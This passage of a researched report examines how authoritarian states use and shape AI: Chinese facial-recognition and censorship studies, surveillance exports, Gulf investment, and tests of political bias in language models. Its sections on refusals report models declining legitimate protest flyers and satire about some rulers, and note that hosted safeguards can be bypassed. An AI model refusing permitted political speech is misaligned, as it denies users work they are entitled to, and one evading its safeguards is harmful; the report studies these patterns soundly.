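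Job advertisements give a better idea of the software's limits. Ryan and colleagues collected 100 from 2025 for people to review online content. Employers asked for "political acumen" and most often offered between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. They needed people to catch satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the Communist Party considers sensitive. Ryan told CIVICUS that new code words, as Winnie the Pooh once was for President Xi Jinping, can still get past the filters for a while. But many of the jobs also involved reporting the software's mistakes so that engineers could correct them, which helped train the software to replace the reviewers. Language models have improved since then.

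Commercial software works poorly in China's minority languages. The country has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans among its 1.4 billion people, too few to repay the cost of an advanced model, so the state is paying for the work itself. In 2023 the Ministry of Education established a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. According to the laboratory's website, the ultimate aim is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would detect topics, follow trends and analyse people's feelings. The laboratory also wants to apply the technology to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, some of which have Uyghur or Tibetan communities.

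A government's statement of purpose is about the best evidence of its intent. It doesn't show that the platform works, and Chinese companies were still advertising for censors who could read Uyghur and Tibetan. The project is directly relevant to whether state sponsorship matters, because the state is directing and funding a tool for monitoring minorities that private companies had little reason to build.

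### Whether facial recognition reduces unrest

The strongest evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government comes from *AI-tocracy*, by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, using a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies had bought from facial-recognition companies. One 2018 contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

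They then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so the police seem to have been reacting to the unrest.

A local economic slump could cause both protests and purchases, however, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to separate the two. On days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular prefecture join in, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. Unrest predicted by the weather also led to purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The police bought more cameras as well. A year after buying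 AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is some of the first systematic evidence that AI can replace people who carry out repression, though it concerns patrol officers and not the soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Whether the purchases reduced unrest is more difficult to establish. A simple comparison would mislead, since the places with the most unrest buy the most AI. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. In simplified form, they estimated

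unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI) + other factors,

where "AI" is the amount that the police had bought by the previous quarter and "weather" is how much unrest the weather would predict. If AI suppresses unrest, c should be negative. They estimated b at 0.92 and c at −0.23. With an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation change towards protest weather therefore increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the increase was 0.69, or about a quarter less. Where they had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras in quantity, the effect of the weather fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

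AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no detectable effect on unrest. This counts against the explanation that well-run local governments might both buy more technology and have fewer protests. The police did not buy AI at random, though, so they may have tightened control in other ways at the same time. The estimate is also imprecise. With all the control variables included, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 2% to one of 54%. The data also come from news reports, so police who became better at keeping incidents out of the news would look better at preventing them.

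Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Weakening the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter would help local police, but it doesn't show that the regime would have fallen otherwise. A sceptic of the fourth premise can fairly say that this is not a great increase in what repression can achieve. However, the study covers only one narrow technology, and its data end before governments had language models that could read everything people write.

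### How repression can pay for innovation

Economists have traditionally expected autocracies to be bad at innovation. Rulers may block new technology that threatens their power, and inventors may invent less because the state could seize what they create. If this were true of AI, authoritarian states would tend to fall behind, and democracies could limit the danger by not sharing their best technology.

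*AI-tocracy* presents evidence against this for facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues looked at companies that won their first police or security contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these companies had produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts.

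Political connections might explain the growth, so the economists also compared these companies with others whose first contracts came from non-security agencies in places with similar unrest. The companies with security contracts still produced nearly ten more products. The gap shrank to about four after adjusting for the size of companies and contracts, and in one version of the analysis it was no longer statistically significant. Security contracts also made companies three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, in an industry where few companies export.

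The probable reason is that a contract supplies data as well as money. A company that trains its software on police video can reuse what it learns in a product for shops. Yang's digital dictator's dilemma also doesn't apply to such data, because people walking past a camera can't censor their faces the way they censor their writing. The finding may therefore not extend to language models, which learn from what people write.

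The study has other limits. The economists counted registered software products, most of which were probably small improvements. They could not tell whether the boom in facial recognition drew talent away from other kinds of AI. They also point out that government contracts have supported innovation in democracies, as when the American defence agency DARPA funded research that led to the internet. The study therefore shows that a ruler's demand for control can finance progress in the technology that provides it, and that political repression need not slow that progress, but not that autocracy is better for AI.

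### Who buys surveillance technology abroad

A second study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI, mostly facial recognition, from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country among the world's 100 largest economies.

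| Supplier | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI, mainly because they tend to be richer and buy more advanced technology in general. Weak democracies and autocracies were slightly more likely to buy it after adjusting for economic size and purchases of other advanced technologies. The difference was much larger for Chinese products. Compared with China's exports of other advanced technologies, its surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a strong democracy. American exports showed no such pattern.

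Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. Their imports of other advanced technologies did not rise in those years, and mature democracies were not more likely to import surveillance AI during unrest. Traffic management and ordinary crime do not easily explain this pattern.

The imports coincided with a decline in the fairness of elections and other political institutions. Beraja and colleagues suggest that China may be exporting its surveillance state along with the technology. But a frightened government may buy cameras while also harassing the opposition and taking other measures, in which case the cameras might contribute little to the decline. The data also have gaps, since they come largely from companies' announcements and news reports, and American companies may keep quiet about sales to unpopular regimes.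 The comparison between China and other exporters gave similar results, though, when the economists left out the United States.

### The United Arab Emirates and Russia

The Emirati record matters more than China's to the question of sponsorship, because Abu Dhabi invests in American AI companies. Chinese companies have also sold surveillance systems to the UAE, as Ryan told CIVICUS. Much less of the Emirati record is public, and the public part consists of court documents, technical research and statements by unnamed people, which deserve different degrees of trust.

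The hacking of dissidents is well documented. In 2016 the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor received text messages with suspicious links and sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The group found that the links would have installed Pegasus, an Israeli spying program, on his phone. He later received a ten-year prison sentence. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve US criminal charges over providing hacking services to an Emirati company. Neither case depended on AI, but hacked phones can supply private messages for AI to read.

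The case that most clearly involves AI is ToTok, a messaging app that offered free calls in the United Arab Emirates, which blocked them on WhatsApp and Skype. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was using the app for covert surveillance, which one of its founders denied. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab linked ToTok to G42 and Sheikh Tahnoun in a 2020 analysis, which The Intercept cites. In a 2025 Wired profile of the sheikh, an engineer who had worked at G42 said that AI analysed all of ToTok's voice, video and text chats for anything the government considered suspicious. If this is true, the government collected people's conversations through an app they had chosen to install. But the claim about AI rests on this one unnamed engineer, whereas the corporate links come from published research. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept.

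Sheikh Tahnoun's positions are public record, but the reports that he oversaw particular hacking operations are allegations that no court has tested. The Intercept also found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up access to Anthropic's models for their staff. It did not report any use of those models for surveillance, and an investment company has many ordinary reasons to buy access to a chatbot.

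The European Court of Human Rights has examined one case from Russia. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from pictures on social media, arrested him in the metro a week later, and had him fined for not giving notice of a one-man demonstration. He said that officers told him the metro's facial-recognition cameras had found him. Russian law did not require police to record their use of the technology, so he could not prove it directly. In 2023 the court accepted that they had used it and ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The case shows that police used facial recognition against peaceful dissent, though a single arrest cannot show how widespread the practice is.

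### Users whom OpenAI has banned

AI companies sometimes see this demand when officials or contractors use their products. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes how the company banned ChatGPT accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would track Uyghurs' movements and compare them with police records, according to Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project*. Another wanted plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would search sites such as X, Facebook and TikTok for political, ethnic or religious content. Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT* reports that this user was supposedly working for a government client, though OpenAI could not verify this.

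OpenAI said that these users had used ChatGPT to write proposals and plan projects, not to run the social media monitoring itself. The Washington Times (2025) reported that some of the other banned users did try to analyse social media data with it. The bans are therefore good evidence that people connected with the Chinese state were designing surveillance tools, but they do not show that anyone built or deployed the tools.

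OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics", meaning the use of AI for surveillance, censorship and control. In one case it describes, a network probably based in China used ChatGPT to write posts opposing American data centres and to target Chinese people abroad. This was covert propaganda rather than surveillance, though both can serve the same government.

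These reports have an obvious bias, because OpenAI promotes its products as "democratic AI" and chooses which cases to publish. They also leave out anyone who uses a model OpenAI cannot monitor. In February 2025 OpenAI described a tool for watching protests in Western countries. The tool appeared to run on Llama, a Meta model with freely downloadable weights. OpenAI could ban the people who had used ChatGPT to improve the tool's code, but it could not switch the tool off. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so the bans cost it almost no business. Banning officials of a government that buys its products or owns its shares would cost it far more, and the reports do not show whether it would do so.

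### Similar tools in democracies

Many democracies use the same kinds of technology. Sania and colleagues compared six systems, including American number-plate readers, British vans with live facial recognition, a Dutch system called SlimmeCheck, Xinjiang's policing platform and Moscow's Sfera. They found overlap in the features that enable abuse, which they had expected to vary significantly with the type of regime. But they deliberately ignored each system's scale and purpose, so the overlap cannot show that the systems do similar amounts of harm.

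Courts outside China also use secret algorithms. Some American courts use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing even though the manufacturer kept the method secret. Ryan and colleagues note that Brazil's courts have developed or adopted more than 140 AI programs. Courts in two Malaysian states have used AI to recommend sentences since 2020.

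Owning such tools is therefore a poor measure of repression. Democracies and autocracies differ more clearly in when they buy them and what people can do about it. After unrest, autocracies and weak democracies imported more Chinese surveillance AI, but mature democracies did not. The mature democracies that did import it saw no decline in the quality of their elections. People in a democracy can take the police to court. In 2020 Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, won a case against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal ruled the use unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. British police revised their rules and kept using the technology, and they now have more of it than when he sued.

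## How a state's speech restrictions enter AI models

Language models can affect what people know because they answer questions about history, politics and the news. A government can influence those answers at four points, some of which require no connection with the developer.

### Where restrictions can enter

A state's speech restrictions first enter a model through its training text. A model starts by learning to predict the next word across a vast collection of writing, most of it from the web. If censors have deleted eyewitness accounts of an event, and newspapers have printed the official version thousands of times, the model will mostly learn the official version, even if nobody at the company wants it to.

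In post-training, the next stage, human raters or other models score the model's answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Companies use this method to teach models not to explain how to build bombs. If the raters give low scores to criticism of a ruler, the model will learn to avoid such criticism too.

A company can also put filters around the finished model. These separate programs check a user's message before the model receives it, or check the answer as it appears, and block anything forbidden. The company can also give the model written instructions in a system prompt, a hidden text that most chatbots receive before each conversation. The prompt could tell the model to obey the law of the user's country or to avoid certain topics.

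When someone downloads a model's weights and runs them elsewhere, the model keeps whatever it learned from its training text and in post-training, but loses the filters and instructions that were part of the original company's service. The new operator can train the model further, and NIST (2026), the US standards institute, points out that people who host such models themselves can bypass the safeguards. Missing knowledge is probably harder to repair than a habit of refusing, since somebody has to notice the gap and supply the text. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* describes tests in which developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official framing.

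Restrictions can also pass from one model to another. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek's R1 model evaded political questions across languages, and that models distilled from it (trained on its answers) did the same. This matters outside China too. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese models with downloadable weights were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track.

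### China's rules and how a developer meets them

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu summarise the main provisions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. Under Article 21, violations are punishable under existing laws, such as the cybersecurity law. Companies completed this registration for 238 services in 2024.

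A national technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical thresholds for these duties. According to Ryan and colleagues, a developer must first exclude any source of training text in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". Reviewers then check at least 4,000 items from each collection of text, images or other data, and at least 96% of those items must comply.

The developer must also prepare a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 categories of risk, from terrorism to violations of core socialist values. When testers put 1,000 random questions to the model, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of questions on forbidden topics but fewer than 5% of permitted questions, such as neutral ones about culture or history.

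A model that refused every political question would meet the 95% refusal limit but fail the 5% one, so the developer has to teach it which questions to refuse and which to answer. Chinese engineers told Initium Media that this was like a game of Whac-a-Mole, because trainers must keep anticipating new euphemisms. A model can still evade a permitted question by giving the official account, which does not count as a refusal.

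In 2024, Fudan University and a state standards institute released a companion set of test questions that illustrates what is forbidden. Its examples of violations of socialist values include asking how citizens can criticise government policy without breaking the law and asking how to plan a peaceful demonstration.

China's regulator keeps checking models after release. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. The state does all this through regulation and doesn't need to own shares in the companies.

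### Tests of Chinese models

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, usually in 100 separate conversations each. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

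About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, though two of the Chinese models did no worse than the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The Chinese models might have refused because they were trained on censored text, or because they were less capable. Pan and Xu found some evidence for the effect of training text, since models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Lower capability wouldn't explain why the Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only one of the four released before the 2023 measures took effect, though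 its academic origins may also have contributed to its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu say that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals, but it is by far the most likely explanation because the regulations explicitly require refusals.

Counting refusals misses censorship within the answers a model does give. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's model seldom refused to answer but often left out critical material or replaced it with official language. The model's reasoning and final answer differed most on sensitive prompts, particularly those about the Chinese government or mobilising people.

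NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures how often a model agrees with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Its latest published score that is clearly comparable across languages is for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In December 2025, CAISI reported that the model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In an evaluation earlier that year, DeepSeek models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro covers ability and cost, but not censorship.

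CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary used the 2025 results to declare that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's announcement. Its criticism of Chinese models therefore calls for some caution. The finding that Kimi was nearly uncensored in Arabic and Spanish is easier to trust, because it doesn't help promote American AI.

### Telling the filter from the weights

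Ryan and colleagues ran a test that helps locate the restrictions. They assembled about 200 images, 160 on 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the rest as controls. They asked models to describe each image and explain its significance in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong). They accessed two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and Z.ai's GLM-4.5V, through both each developer's own international service and American hosts.

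| Model | Host | Sensitive images that the model responded to |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | Under 30% |
| Qwen | American, asked in English | 98% |
| Qwen | American, asked in simplified Chinese | 80% |
| Qwen | American, asked in traditional Chinese | 65% |
| GLM | Z.ai | None on party leaders or Uyghur protests; under 30% on five other topics |
| GLM | American | Nearly all |

Most of the refusals therefore came from the developers' filters. Alibaba's service returned error messages about "inappropriate content", and its filter also blocked 15% of the control images, which mainly showed protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches. On the American host, Qwen responded to every control image but still refused up to 35% of the sensitive ones. It almost always refused with a generated reply rather than an error message, so these refusals probably came from its training.

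Even on American servers, the Chinese models' descriptions of Tiananmen images also tended to omit words such as "crackdown". Answers varied with the language of the question as well. When Baidu's Ernie was shown a photograph of a London protest by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, its answer in English mentioned the movement's persecution, but its answer in simplified Chinese urged the user to resist "the infiltration of cults". CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported in October 2026 that the downloadable Qwen contained no information about Tiananmen Square.

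The test may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Ryan and colleagues told each model its name and developer beforehand, which could have made a Chinese model more likely to apply the rules it was trained to follow.

### State media in the training text

Censored text can also influence models that no Chinese regulator controls. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for articles that the Chinese government had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which made up 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and were about 41 times as numerous as those from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and political institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not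 remove most of this material.

The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Meta's Llama 2, whose original training data included little Chinese, on different kinds of Chinese writing. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Unscripted state-controlled news and general web text had weaker effects. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answer described China as a democratic country, whereas the original model's answer had described it as an autocracy.

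Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in different languages. Nine assistants read pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without knowing which one answered a question asked in Chinese. They judged that answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but only about half the time when the subject was not China. The researchers also tested 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within that country. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to give more favourable answers about the government in the local language.

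The language gap could have arisen without state influence, because people writing in Chinese may be more patriotic anyway. The Llama experiment shows that state media can produce such a gap, but it used a small model and artificial training. It is therefore uncertain how much of the slant in commercial models comes from state media.

The pattern has persisted as models have improved. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on current models in 2026, and every one was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable of nine models in both languages, which suggests that its developer's choices add to the effect of the training text. A government gains influence through training text by publishing a great deal and silencing its critics, so a lab that refused all authoritarian investment would still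 train on the resulting text.

### Refusals to criticise foreign rulers

American models also refuse to criticise some governments more often than others, according to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). The Board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, and Meta funds it through an independent trust.

The Board tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and asked each model five times for a protest flyer and five times for a satirical poem about each target. Each model therefore received 200 requests for each group of places.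 The requests were in English and came from Australia, where such criticism is legal. The Board switched off the cloud providers' optional safety filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves.

On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones, but individual refusal rates varied widely.

| Model | Developer | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
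|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

The averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, refused roughly 45% and 66% between them. The Chinese models did no worse here than several American ones, although they had done much worse on Pan and Xu's questions about China. Google's two models behaved quite differently, so developers can evidently avoid the gap.

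Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It wrote none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand, and sometimes explained that it could not criticise any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarchy. The Board warns that such explanations do not reliably show why a model refused.

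An Australian who wants to protest against the Saudi government may therefore get less help than one protesting against the British government, even if no sponsor asked for this. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that neither this study nor the one by Waight and colleagues shows deliberate manipulation of American models by Beijing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond to her questions, and Meta declined to comment.

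The Board could not establish the cause. It lists biases in the training text, the effects of post-training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, perhaps in combination. Foreign laws only partly explain the results. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate even though it has free speech, while Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Turkey's president even though Turkey punishes such criticism. The models may have been reacting to subjects that people often describe as sensitive.

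Concern for the user's safety may also explain the models' behavior. When the Board asked for opinions, 57% of the answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. A model that receives a request through a programming interface normally has no information about the user's location, so it may have responded as if somebody in Bangkok would hand out the flyer. Protecting users would be a decent aim for a developer to build in, but it lets the harshest laws limit the help that people in other countries get from a model.

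*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) suggests that restrictions are usually suited to a provider's domestic audience. Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or omissions in all three groups, and most fit this pattern. The Board's comparison covered ten places and two kinds of request, too few to establish how often restrictions extend beyond the domestic audience.

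### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor in February that OpenAI and G42 were working on a version of ChatGPT tuned for the UAE. OpenAI officials confirmed they were designing it for the Emirati government to use. Unnamed people familiar with the work said this version would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions, though the details were not final.

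The most serious claim, that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, comes from one unnamed person who worked on the project. Even if the claim is accurate, it does not show that OpenAI agreed to provide this.

OpenAI would make the changes in post-training, because training a separate model from scratch would cost too much. Any political slant would then be only in the weights of the Emirati version. OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, with adjustments where Emirati law prohibits content, and to tell users when such a restriction affected their request.

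The relationship has since grown with the agreements of November 2026, but outsiders cannot tell from a government supply contract what the model will refuse. They could find out by putting the same political questions to the Emirati and global versions, if they had access to both. It is also unclear whether Abu Dhabi's investments helped it get a special version, since any large customer might ask for one. The case does support the modest form of the first premise in the argument about sponsors, because a sponsoring state is getting a model adapted to its wishes.

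### Humain's models in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia needs no such negotiation, because its sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, whose chatbot, Humain Chat, runs on the ALLaM model. Gizmodo's *Saudi AI Firm Launches Halal Chatbot* reports Humain's claim that ALLaM was trained on one of the largest Arabic datasets ever assembled. Bloomberg said the chatbot might comply with government censorship, and Gizmodo considered this unquestionably true, but neither outlet is reported to have tested it. It is a reasonable guess, since Saudi courts have jailed people for what they wrote online and a state-owned company would be unlikely to let its chatbot mock the crown prince.

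Humain has since released another model, Humain M3. In September, Huxiu's *中东土豪，扫货AI* (2026) reported that Humain had built it on MiniMax M3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company MiniMax released in June. The article also calls Humain M3 the first Saudi model in Arabic, although ALLaM came earlier, so its other details may be unreliable.

If the report is right, Humain began with whatever restrictions MiniMax's training had left in the weights, and could add Saudi ones in its own post-training. The Chinese restrictions might be weak in Arabic, as they were in Kimi, but MiniMax is a different company and may have trained its model differently. Either way, the Saudi state would have a capable model that it could alter without asking an American lab.

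Democratic governments also use their buying power to influence the output of AI models. Gizmodo cites the Trump administration's plan to require companies that want federal contracts to keep their models free of "ideological biases" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. American companies and voters can publicly challenge such a requirement, while Saudi citizens cannot safely challenge their government's restrictions.

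### The case for adapting to local law

Companies can reply that complying with local speech laws is ordinary business. Facebook, Google and Apple have removed content for years in countries whose laws required it, and few people object when American companies comply with Germany's ban on Holocaust denial. A company that obeyed only the foreign laws it agreed with would be claiming a good deal of power for itself.

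They can add that a restricted model is better than none. Most people want help with work, study or their health, and lose little if the chatbot won't discuss the royal family. Albergotti also expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media, because users can trick a model into ignoring its limits or run an unrestricted one on a phone.

The argument from access is strong where people would otherwise have no access to a model. In the UAE, however, OpenAI planned to keep the global version available, so the case for the special version depends on what it adds. Fluency in the local dialect is a real benefit, but a model can be fluent without following a political line.

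Speech restrictions can also be harder to notice in an AI model than in a search engine. When a search engine removes a page in one country, the page remains available elsewhere, and the company can tell users that something is missing. A model with altered training can give a fluent answer without showing that anything is missing. Pan and Xu argue that this does the most harm to people who know little about politics, because they ask in order to learn. The restrictions can also affect harmless subjects. DeepSeek's model refused to give the researchers travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao.

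Notices to users would answer part of this objection. The Oversight Board, which bases its advice on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has affected an answer, and to name the country. It also wants them to publish their responses to government requests. OpenAI's plan for the ordinary ChatGPT in the UAE partly meets these recommendations.

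The defence is therefore fairly good for a model that openly refuses to produce what a published law forbids, and does so only in the country concerned. It is much weaker for a model that produces arguments for the government, since a company can obey a ban on insulting a monarch without promoting him. The harm from such a model would depend on who used it. Officials in Abu Dhabi already know the monarchy's views, but schoolchildren who used the same model for their history lessons might not realise that they were reading those views.

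## What a state gains by owning shares in an AI company

Abu Dhabi is an investor in OpenAI as well as a customer. Shares can bring an investor profit, votes, information, leverage and soft power, which here means influence from a company's hope of future money. A Gulf fund that backs a successful lab will make a profit, but it is harder to establish whether it gets much else. Anthropic is the best case to examine, because its chief executive wrote down his reasons for taking Gulf money and its stock-market listing in November 2026 made its voting rules public.

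### What shares can bring

A state can spend the profit from its shares on anything, including its police. This profit adds least to the power of a state that is already rich. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds manage well over $1 trillion, so a gain of a few billion dollars will hardly affect how many police officers or cameras it can afford. People can still object to enriching a repressive ruler, since that objection doesn't depend on how he spends the money.

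Shareholders with voting rights can elect directors and approve mergers. A state with enough votes could replace the chief executive, and the new chief executive could loosen the company's rules on surveillance or change what its models refuse to do. Replacing the chief executive usually takes a majority of the votes, or a large block of shares in a company whose other shares are spread among many owners.

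Private companies usually send their larger investors financial statements and budgets. Directors hear much more, as do board observers, who attend meetings without voting. They may find out when the next model will be ready, what it can do and where the company's security is weak. These details could help a state plan a theft of the model's weights, far more than financial statements would.

Shares that a state has already paid for give it little leverage over an AI company, because the company keeps the money even if the state sells the shares to someone else. The state can still threaten to withhold its next investment.

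Soft power works without a threat. Executives who hope a state will invest more next year might cut a critical sentence from a report, or take longer to ban accounts belonging to its police, before anybody asks them to. Such decisions leave almost no record, so soft power is hard to prove or rule out.

### Half a percent of the company and a tenth of the next round

Suppose a fund puts $5 billion into a company valued at $965 billion, as Anthropic was in May 2026. It gets about 0.5% of the company and no control. Now suppose the company plans to raise another $65 billion on the same terms and expects the fund to supply a tenth of it. The fund can decide whether that $6.5 billion arrives, and its share of the new money is almost twenty times its share of the company.

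How much a refusal would hurt the company depends on the other investors. If they supply the $6.5 billion at the same price, the company loses nothing. If the company has to cut its pre-investment valuation by 2%, from $900 billion to $882 billion, to attract them, the existing owners give up another 0.13% of the company, worth about $1.2 billion. If nobody else provides the money, the company has $6.5 billion less to spend on chips.

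A company that cared only about money would compare this loss with the cost of doing what the fund wanted. If it saw a 10% chance that refusing would drive the fund away, at a loss of $1.2 billion, its expected loss would be $120 million, and it would grant any favour that cost less. Helping the fund's government to spy on dissidents could cost far more than that in resignations, lawsuits and lost customers, but leaving one country out of a report on AI and repression would cost almost nothing. So a small shareholder can probably get cheap favours and silence, because the company wants its money in the next funding round rather than because of the shares it already holds.

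OpenAI's latest fundraising had similar proportions. In October, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that MGX and other Emirati funds might supply up to $10 billion of a $30 billion round. At the planned valuation of $1.4 trillion, $10 billion would have been a third of the money raised and bought about 0.7% of the company. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI received $11 billion on 6 November, with up to $9 billion more possible. Its sources did not name the investors, so it is not known how much of the money was Emirati. OpenAI had presented its original price as fixed but accepted a lower one. Investors may have bargained it down, although AI shares were also falling at the time. There is no sign that they bargained over anything except price.

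A lab can also have leverage over a state fund. If the lab has more willing investors than it needs, it may exclude a fund that makes awkward requests from the next round. MGX is unusually protected against this because it owns shares in several competing labs and can put its money into a rival instead.

### Anthropic's refusal of Saudi money

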